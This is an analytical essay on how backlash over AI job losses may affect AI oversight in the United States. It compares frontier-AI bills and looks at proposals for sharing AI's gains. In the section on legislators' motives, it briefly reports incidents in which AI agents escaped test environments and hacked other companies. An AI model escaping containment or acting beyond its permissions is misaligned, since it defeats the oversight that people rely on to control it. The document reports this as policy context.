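Republicans and Democrats had not divided clearly over AI by the end of 2026. Local votes against data centres looked similar in Republican and Democratic areas. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were jointly pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

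There are also signs of a split. When Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it had sponsors from both parties. By December, his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, had put out a revised version that he had not formally joined, though she said they were still talking. His absence is weak evidence of a split, but worth watching.

### Speeding up AI to pay for relief

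A government facing mass displacement will need money, and AI companies may be the most obvious source. If it pays displaced workers out of taxes on AI profits, it will have a reason to keep those profits growing. Suppose every adult receives $2,000 a year from such a tax, and regulators want a safety pause that would cut AI profits by a quarter. Everyone would notice losing $500 a year, but they might never hear about the accident the pause prevented.

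This is the most speculative of the ways a backlash could weaken oversight. Alaska's oil dividend is the closest comparison in this history, and Alaskans defend it fiercely, but the state was already eager to drill before it paid anyone. The evidence is better for a milder version, in which politicians respond to worries about jobs by promoting AI. They mostly did this in the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied.

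### How a drug scandal produced a regulator

Public anger has also led to strong oversight. Until 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug without proving that it worked, as long as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days.

In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. While she delayed, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States, because the FDA had never approved it.

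Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. He wanted lower prices as well as better evidence, and by June 1962 his colleagues had gutted his bill. On 15 July, The Washington Post told Kelsey's story. Public outrage revived the bill, Congress passed it without opposition, and President Kennedy signed it in October. It required companies to prove that a drug worked and wait for FDA approval before selling it.

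The scandal led to a law so quickly partly because a draft already existed. It also mattered that a skilled official had the power to say no, since the Italian towns lost officials like this under populist mayors. The public was frightened and angry about unsafe drugs, so only the bill's safety measures passed. Kefauver's measures to reduce prices, including limits on drug patents, were dropped.

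The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market. But the backlash had a lasting effect, since the requirement for approval is still in force more than sixty years later. The case is a weaker guide to a backlash over job losses, because Congress has no clear thing to forbid when the accounting profession shrinks, as it does when a drug frightens the public.

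### Three federal proposals on frontier AI

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate *frontier AI*, meaning the most advanced models. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

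| Proposal | Who tests the models | What distinguishes it | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm that models do to third parties | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before each release | A Democratic senator |
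| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A Democratic representative |

The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would let the government require companies to keep people in meaningful control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this requirement could amount to a ban on fully automating the research. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

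Congressional proposals on state AI laws changed considerably in six months. In June, Trahan and Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the July bill that followed also aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, though part of it may reflect Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act.

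Advancing a bill through committee is also easier than enacting it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### How much do the proposals owe to job fears?

Concern about job losses apparently had little to do with the SAFE AI Act. None of its three sponsors mentions jobs when explaining their reasons in a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Her colleague Don Beyer mentions recent AI incidents and experts' warnings.

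Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, had given similar reasons earlier. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he wrote mainly about threats to humanity and about developers losing control of AI agents, and mentioned economic disruption only in passing.

The groups lobbying Congress made the same case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined a coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September to demand binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). In the letter, the coalition cited incidents over the summer involving multiple AI agents and accounts from several whistleblowers. It did not mention employment, even though Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns for guaranteed income, signed the letter.

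The dates also suggest that the incidents prompted the campaign. Schiff's essay, the coalition's letter and the push by Hawley and Blumenthal all came within four days in September, seven weeks before the midterm elections in which opponents of data centres did well. The elections may have encouraged the stronger proposals that followed, but they came too late to have started the campaign for them.

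The powers that Hashim and colleagues describe would do nothing for a displaced worker. A Congress responding mainly to lost jobs would be more likely to start with layoff rules or unemployment benefits. Still, a senator who hears constantly from voters about jobs may choose to talk about rogue AI agents, because that argument appeals to both parties and suggests an obvious law. Job fears may also have made people more distrustful of AI companies, and so more alarmed by the incidents.

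In this case, fear of dangerous AI led to safety proposals, much as fear of dangerous drugs led to a drug safety law. That is encouraging for AI oversight, but only weak evidence that job losses would help it.

### What happens if governments wait

McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* that politicians who put off regulation will end up with worse rules. As they wait, pressure builds, and they become more likely to pass hasty rules in response to a crisis. Such rules could fail to protect people and badly damage American competitiveness.

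McGuire's urgency comes partly from the pace of AI. He cites two studies which concluded that the capabilities of leading models had been doubling about every four months since 2024. He expects models to be about 250 times more capable by the presidential election of November 2028, which is roughly eight more doublings (2⁸ = 256) over 32 months. It isn't clear what that increase would mean for a particular job, such as an insurance clerk's. But if AI advances at anything like this pace, a law that takes four years to negotiate will regulate systems that nobody uses any more.

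McGuire expects job losses to be one of several causes of the pressure, along with misuse, surveillance and military uses. He doubts that productivity figures will console people who have lost their livelihoods.

The argument is right about pressure but oversimplifies the effect of delay. Congress rushed the 1962 drug law through within three months of the newspaper story, yet the law has lasted because Kefauver had spent years preparing it. Delay does the most damage when nobody uses the time to draft legislation. The United States was better prepared in December 2026 than six months earlier, because three detailed proposals would be ready if a crisis came in 2027. But those proposals concern dangerous models, so if the crisis is mass unemployment, Congress may have no suitable proposal ready and resort to a moratorium.

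Delay also has some benefits. Legislators now know more about how AI agents escape from test environments than they did when such escapes were hypothetical, and an early law might have regulated the wrong thing.

### When nobody needs the workers

All of this assumes that angry people can make governments respond. Some researchers fear that AI will take away that ability. If it does, having no backlash might be a worse sign than having one.

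*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each replacement can look sensible to whoever makes it, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors. But each replacement also gives governments and companies less reason to respond to what people want.

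The losses then reinforce each other. People who earn less have less money to spend on politics, so laws increasingly favour whoever owns or runs the AI systems, and those laws make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end with humanity permanently unable to influence its own future, even if no AI system rebels.

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument in *The Intelligence Curse*, which is mostly about ordinary people losing power to governments and companies. They start from the *resource curse*, the theory that rulers who live off oil have little reason to educate their people or listen to them, because the money does not come from the people's work. AI could have the same effect everywhere. They expect companies to hire fewer junior staff first, then replace more senior people. The first step closely resembles the shortfall in white-collar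 hiring in the United States.

The commitment problem becomes much harder to solve when AI produces most of a country's output, because strikes give workers less leverage. If workers produce 80 of every 100 dollars of output, a general strike costs employers 80 dollars, and they will concede a lot to end it. If workers produce only 5 dollars and AI produces the other 95, employers can wait. Translators who have already lost their jobs have no work to withhold, so they lack the leverage dockworkers get from being able to close a port.

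### Reasons to doubt it

People who lose their jobs can still vote, which gives them some political power. Pensioners do not work, yet politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. This argument is strong but perhaps not decisive. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and an elected government stays in power only if soldiers and officials obey it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when AI does the work of soldiers and officials too.

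It is also uncertain how far the resource curse holds. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Drago and Laine themselves discuss Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. If institutions can protect people from the curse, it would be useful to work out how to strengthen them before the money arrives.

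Another objection is that AI could give people new power. If it reliably did what its users wanted, a tenants' group could get the legal and economic advice that only a large company can afford today. But the company would have the same tools and more money to run them. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that an AI system can serve an institution faithfully even if it has stopped serving people.

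Kapoor and colleagues offer a different reason for doubt. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think people and organisations will change much more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI transforms society. Drug discovery may speed up, for example, while clinical trials still take years. Two of them had already set out this view in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

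Workers keep some bargaining power while such bottlenecks last, because people staff most of them. However, Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every bottleneck. They call existing institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they also want faster trials. They argue that *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the most neglected defence and should become central. They think slowing AI down can gain useful time but is not enough.

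This is a good answer to anyone who expects people to lose their influence within a few years, but a weaker one to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about slow change. If organisations take twenty years to replace their staff instead of five, people have longer to secure protections, but employers and governments will still need them less at the end. Whether people use the extra time, for example to reform institutions, depends on politics.

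### What decides the outcome

How a backlash affects AI oversight probably depends most on what is in the draft laws available when anger peaks. With both Kefauver's bill and the American proposals of 2026, politicians responded to a scare with rules that someone had already worked out. No comparable set of rules exists for AI job losses, so a wave of layoffs would be more likely to produce bans on whatever people can see.

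The effect on oversight also depends on whom voters blame. If they blame AI companies, they may support a regulator with power over those companies. If they blame foreigners, as many people hurt by automation did, they may elect someone who has no interest in AI policy but damages courts and expert agencies while pursuing other goals. If they blame experts and officials, the regulator itself becomes a target.

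Oversight is more likely to survive a hostile government if Congress has written it into law, its staff have secure posts and members of both parties helped to create it. The American system at the end of 2026 met few of these conditions. Pre-release approval depended on the president, and the strongest proposal had one Republican sponsor. Two more Republican sponsors would be a better sign that oversight would last than any poll about AI.

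Ordinary people's influence over AI oversight may depend on when a backlash comes. They have the most leverage while employers still need their work, governments still need their taxes and most of those who will lose out don't yet know who they are. But few people feel much urgency at that stage. If Drago and Laine are right, a backlash that comes only after the jobs have gone would be angrier but much easier to ignore.

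## Proposals for sharing AI's gains

Congress has three detailed proposals for controlling dangerous AI models but none as well developed for dealing with mass unemployment. It does have plenty of ideas to draw on. Many come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose products could cause the job losses. One senator wants the public to own a 50% stake in such companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic suggest

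In an April 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, the paper leaves open where the fund's money would come from. OpenAI also suggested that employers and unions test a 32-hour week at full pay, and that governments raise taxes on large capital gains, on companies' "sustained AI-driven returns" and on automated labour.

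*20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of its own proposals, includes a safety net that expands automatically. The government would set a threshold for disruption from AI in advance, and cash, training and wage insurance would grow once the economy passed it. Workers would also get a formal say in how their employers use AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes these ideas as "early and exploratory", and the company had received more than 400 responses by June.

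Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) collects nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside experts, without necessarily endorsing them. Some make sense even if AI does little harm to workers, such as paying employers $10,000 a year to train people on the job. For moderate job losses, the paper describes Automation Adjustment Assistance, a programme modelled on TAA that might start at about $700 million a year. It also discusses taxes on computing power or on *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models produce. For severe losses, it considers national wealth funds and new taxes on consumption or business wealth.

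In a newer framework from June, Anthropic (2026) ties its suggestions mainly to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would start giving every American an investment account, funded partly with shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. People who had searched unsuccessfully for a first job could also get these payments, which matters because AI seems so far to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the country might need a *basic income*, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but Anthropic isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that scenario.

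Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to research and trials of promising policies.

### Public ownership of AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their shares to a public fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* explains that a seven-member commission would oversee the fund and that the government would gain voting rights and seats on company boards. Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the fund would be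 worth an estimated $7 trillion and would initially pay out 5% a year, or about $1,000 per person.

President Trump has instead discussed AI companies voluntarily giving the government stakes. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that Sam Altman suggested 5% from each leading company. According to the American Action Forum, the Trump administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, partly by converting government loans into shares. The administration may therefore be able to accept AI shares without a new law, but a later president might be able to sell them just as easily.

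Public ownership could either weaken or strengthen AI oversight. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, gives the government a reason to help the company grow. A government with half of the votes could force a company to delay a dangerous model, but it would lose more money from the delay than any other shareholder.

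The Sanders proposal was still a bill in August 2026. The federal government now puts money into investment accounts for newborns, and officials have considered adding AI shares to them, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. But no US law yet provides a national basic income, taxes automated work or sets up an adjustment programme for people who lose jobs to AI.

### A budget for displaced workers

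Suppose AI displaces 15 million American workers over ten years, the top of Goldman Sachs's forecast, or 1.5 million a year. Each had earned $60,000, and the government replaces half of that for two years. About 3 million people would then be receiving support at any time:

annual cost = 3 million × $60,000 × 0.5 = $90 billion

Automation Adjustment Assistance, at $700 million a year, would give 3 million displaced people about $233 each. The program is meant to grow with the number of people displaced, but its budget would have to grow about 130-fold to give each of them $30,000 a year.

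The Sanders bill amounts to a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares. If the fund really were worth $7 trillion and paid out 5% a year, it would bring in $350 billion a year, nearly four times the $90 billion the programme needs. A 10% tax on AI companies' sales would raise $90 billion only if those sales reached $900 billion.

The cost rises quickly if more people are out of work for longer. Goldman's figure of 15 million workers is about 9% of the workforce, so an increase in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. Supporting them at the same rate would cost $300 billion a year. At 20% unemployment, the top of the range in Amodei's forecast, the cost would be about $800 billion, more than twice the income from the Sanders fund.

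The $350 billion figure is also optimistic. Investors might value AI companies less if the government took half their shares. A company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividend, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. Sanders also wants to spend the money on everyone. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) mentions housing and other public needs as well as dividends. An equal dividend of $1,000 would give a displaced worker one thirtieth of the $30,000 in this budget.

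A basic income large enough to live on would cost much more. At $1,000 a month for roughly 260 million American adults, it would come to about $3.1 trillion a year, nine times the Sanders fund's income. The government could recover some of that through higher taxes on people who still had good incomes, but Congress would first have to pass those taxes.

### Why wage taxes fall short when people need help

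Each displaced worker in this budget also stops paying tax on a $60,000 wage. If that tax was 20% of pay, the government loses $12,000 a year per person, or $36 billion a year for 3 million people, on top of the $90 billion. Some would find new work and pay tax on it, but a programme that relies on wage taxes generally loses income as job losses raise its costs.

Tax revenue can fall even while the economy is booming. Anthropic points out that the United States taxes income from work much more heavily than income from capital, such as profits and rising share prices. Suppose workers earn $60 and are taxed at 25%, while owners of capital earn $40 and are taxed at 10%. The government collects $15 + $4 = $19. AI then raises total income to $120, but wages fall to $40 and capital income doubles to $80. The government now collects $10 + $8 = $18, less than before, although total income has risen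 by 20% and more people need support.

Governments could share AI's gains by taxing capital more, but companies can move profits abroad, and investors can delay tax on a gain by not selling. A value-added tax, which governments collect on what people buy, is harder to avoid, and every rich member of the OECD except the United States has one. But displaced workers would also have to pay it, even though their incomes had fallen.

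Taxes on AI would collect more as AI did more of the work. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic describes, suggest that a tax on tokens sold to people may suit an economy where people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might raise more, though it would discourage investment.

Shares avoid part of this problem because their value should rise when income shifts from workers to AI companies. But they are imperfect insurance, because competition could make AI very cheap. AI could then displace many workers while most of the gains go to the businesses that use it and to their customers. In that case, a fund that owned only AI companies would do badly when displaced workers needed it. A fund that also invested in the wider economy, as OpenAI suggests, would be safer.

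### The layoff trap

The proposals so far concern how to help people after they lose their jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether companies will cut so many jobs that the companies themselves end up worse off. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it keeps all the savings in wages. But the worker then spends less, and most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies.

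Suppose ten identical companies share the same customers. A task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, so automation saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 of pay on these companies' products. The paper uses the same proportions in one of its illustrations. The companies together lose $35 in sales, but the one that automated loses only $3.50.

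Companies also have to fit AI into their work, and this gets harder with each further task. Suppose the cost rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. A company acting alone automates until this cost reaches $70 − $3.50 = $66.50, which means 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten companies could decide together, they would count the whole $35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. In general,

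share each company automates = (saving − lost sales ÷ number of companies) ÷ cost of fitting AI to the hardest task

share that is best for all the companies = (saving − lost sales) ÷ cost of fitting AI to the hardest task

If every company stops automating at 35%, each earns about $6 more per task than before AI, compared with only about $1 more if they all go to 66.5%, where far more people have lost their jobs. But a company that stopped at 35% while its nine rivals continued would earn about $4 less per task than before AI. Each company is therefore better off automating further, even if it can see that they would all earn more by stopping at 35%. More competition makes the problem worse, because each company then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

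Neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes this choice. A basic income gives customers more to spend, but a company receives its share of that spending whether or not it automates another task. If the government takes 30% of profits, the choice that earns the most before tax still earns the most after it. According to the model, the full remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $31.50 here. This tax reduces the company's gain per task from $66.50 to $35, so it stops automating at 35%.

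In the model, help that goes only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, reduces over-automation because it replaces some of the lost spending. Giving workers a share of profits also reduces it somewhat. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against judging every kind of basic income by their result. Even the simple kind raises living standards in their model, though it doesn't slow the layoffs.

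The model covers a single period in one industry of identical companies. In its basic form, wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits in the industry. In versions where wages can fall or owners spend some of their profits there, over-automation usually shrinks but does not disappear.

The model's main weakness is that it treats spending that leaves the industry as if it had disappeared. Owners who save $70 in wages can spend or invest it elsewhere, and somebody gets paid to make what they buy. The model also leaves out a central bank, which could cut interest rates if total spending fell, and a government running a deficit to support demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. That is true if total spending falls, but the model overstates the problem if the spending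 mostly moves to other industries.

The model makes the testable prediction that profits should fall while companies lay off large numbers of people. The researchers acknowledge that displacement has not yet reached that scale. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little rather than too much. For now, the model justifies studying a tax on automation but only weakly supports introducing one. Such a tax would also be hard to collect from a company that automates a job before hiring anyone to do it, although the researchers think payroll and purchasing records could help.

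### How the proposals compare with past schemes

The table compares the AI proposals on features that seemed to matter in past compensation schemes, such as bargaining power and attention to people's standing. Several proposals are still too vague to judge fully.

| Proposal | Money set aside in advance | Visibility | Bargaining by those affected | Protection from repeal | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
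| OpenAI's wealth fund | Undecided | High if it pays a regular dividend | None so far | Undecided | Little |
| Sanders's fund | Yes, in shares | High | Only as voters | Ordinary law, but recipients would defend it | Little |
| Voluntary stakes | Yes, if companies give them | Depends on who gets the money | None | Weak | Little |
| 32-hour week | No | High | Strong where there are unions | Depends on each contract | Keeps people in work |
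| Automation Adjustment Assistance | No | Low, if it resembles TAA | Weak | Weak | Some, through retraining |
| Investment accounts | Yes | High, with a named account | Only as voters | Strong for money already paid in | Little |
| Basic income | No | Very high | Only as voters | Weak at first, stronger once people rely on it | Little |

Investment accounts come closest to solving the commitment problem because the government pays before people lose their jobs and would struggle to take back money they already own. But the accounts grow slowly. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,280 after five years and $2,650 after twenty. Anthropic accepts that the accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

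The 32-hour week is the only proposal here that gives unions a direct role, and it lets people keep their jobs. But if someone works 32 hours instead of 40 for the same weekly pay, each hour costs the employer 25% more. Unless people get as much done in the shorter week, the employer has a stronger reason to replace them with AI. The proposal also does nothing for people who have no job.

Automation Adjustment Assistance looks like the weakest proposal, because it would probably require the same slow investigations into why each job disappeared as Trade Adjustment Assistance. Wage insurance has better evidence, but most of it comes from the United States. Anthropic notes that studies of similar schemes in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

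Both companies also want governments to pay for more work in care, education and community services. This could help people who would want a job even if they didn't need the pay. Anthropic recognises that measures that keep income tied to employment are useful in a temporary shock, but could become harmful if there is permanently too little work. A government will probably have to choose such measures before it knows whether the shock is temporary.

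### Who writes the settlement

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Hall argues that AI companies cannot write this settlement, however good their ideas. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers, a mass movement for old-age pensions and Huey Long, a senator who wanted to redistribute wealth. Hall compares the AI companies' papers to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun. The people who will lose their jobs don't yet know it, so nobody can accept the offer for them. Hall expects that once they organise, they will see that the companies designed the offer partly to protect themselves, and will ask for much more.

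Demands for a share of AI's gains already exceed the offers. In May 2026 Hall could find no bill that addressed mass displacement, but Sanders published one in June. It would take ten times the share that Altman was reportedly suggesting two weeks later. The bill is also evidence against Hall's expectation that radical demands would come only after heavy job losses.

A settlement introduced by those in power could conceivably work. Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance for German workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from the socialists, and it has lasted. But Bismarck already faced an organised workers' movement, which for the AI companies is still only a possibility.

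Hall wants companies to concentrate on measurement, because they can see who uses AI and for what. Governments need that information to tell whether AI is causing job losses, and workers could use it when they bargain. Hall also favours *automatic triggers*, rules that start compensation once measured unemployment passes a set level. Companies could commit now to share profits under such a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest triggers for public benefits, so their position on this is closer to Hall's than the rest of the argument implies.

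Triggers are attractive partly because people can support them without agreeing about the future of AI. Someone who expects few job losses can support a trigger in the belief that it will never cost anything. Once a trigger is in place, supporters of compensation also don't need Congress to act during a crisis. Opponents would have to persuade Congress to stop the payments, which a determined majority could still do.

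A trigger based on the unemployment rate could miss people who have stopped looking for work. In the economists' rapid-progress scenario, many people leave the workforce by 2030 but unemployment reaches only 6%, so a trigger set at 10% would never fire. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better measure, because it includes those who have stopped looking but leaves out most students and retired people. With this measure, governments wouldn't need to prove that AI caused each job loss. Anthropic also wants governments to track more than the unemployment rate.

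A US federal programme dating from 1970 uses a trigger to lengthen unemployment benefits in states where many people are out of work. Anthropic notes that the programme can respond late and inconsistently, and that Congress has often had to fill the gap with emergency laws. Even a good trigger is of little use if the office behind it can't pay people. During the pandemic, many states' outdated systems took months to deliver extra benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

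States can modernise their payment systems whether or not AI causes mass unemployment, which is one of the better reasons to act early. Acting early also lets people agree on insurance before they know who will need it, and gives accounts and funds time to grow. Hall would not introduce radical policies yet, because experts have been confidently wrong before, as when many in the 1960s expected a "population bomb". But he wants researchers to draft and test them now, so that a frightened Congress has a better option than banning data centres.

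### Countries that host no AI companies

Sanders's dividend would go to people in the United States. Most of the other proposals also assume that the country losing the jobs can tax the companies that gain, but many countries can't. Anthropic says the right policies will depend partly on where companies develop their models, and cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection.

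A country without AI companies can still tax AI that its own businesses buy. If a Kenyan bank replaces clerks with an American AI model, Kenya can tax what the bank pays for it. One proposal in Anthropic's 2025 paper would divide taxes on business profits according to where customers are, which would also give Kenya a share.

Neither tax helps a country whose workers lose jobs serving customers abroad. Suppose an American airline closes its call centre in the Philippines and uses AI in Texas instead. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, but the AI company has sold nothing there. Only money from other countries could replace that income, and voters who are reluctant to compensate displaced workers at home are unlikely to pay for those abroad. OpenAI's twenty ideas include an international network for sharing information about AI risks, but no plan to transfer money between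 countries.

Such a country could buy shares in foreign AI companies in advance. Researchers in Britain, whose AI industry is much smaller than that of the United States, have proposed an AI Bond that would invest in AI and spread the returns across the country. A rich country could afford to do this on a large scale, but a poor one would have to spend money it needs for schools and hospitals on shares that might lose value.

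If only one country taxes automation, companies may automate elsewhere, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. They suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon. Governments would then need to agree on what counts as automated work, which is harder to measure than tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The postwar trade bargain left each government to look after its own people, which worked best in countries that could afford it. If AI's profits go mostly to a few countries, governments elsewhere will have less to offer voters who lose their jobs. Those governments may also see little reason to join an international AI safety agreement that seems to benefit mainly people in other countries.
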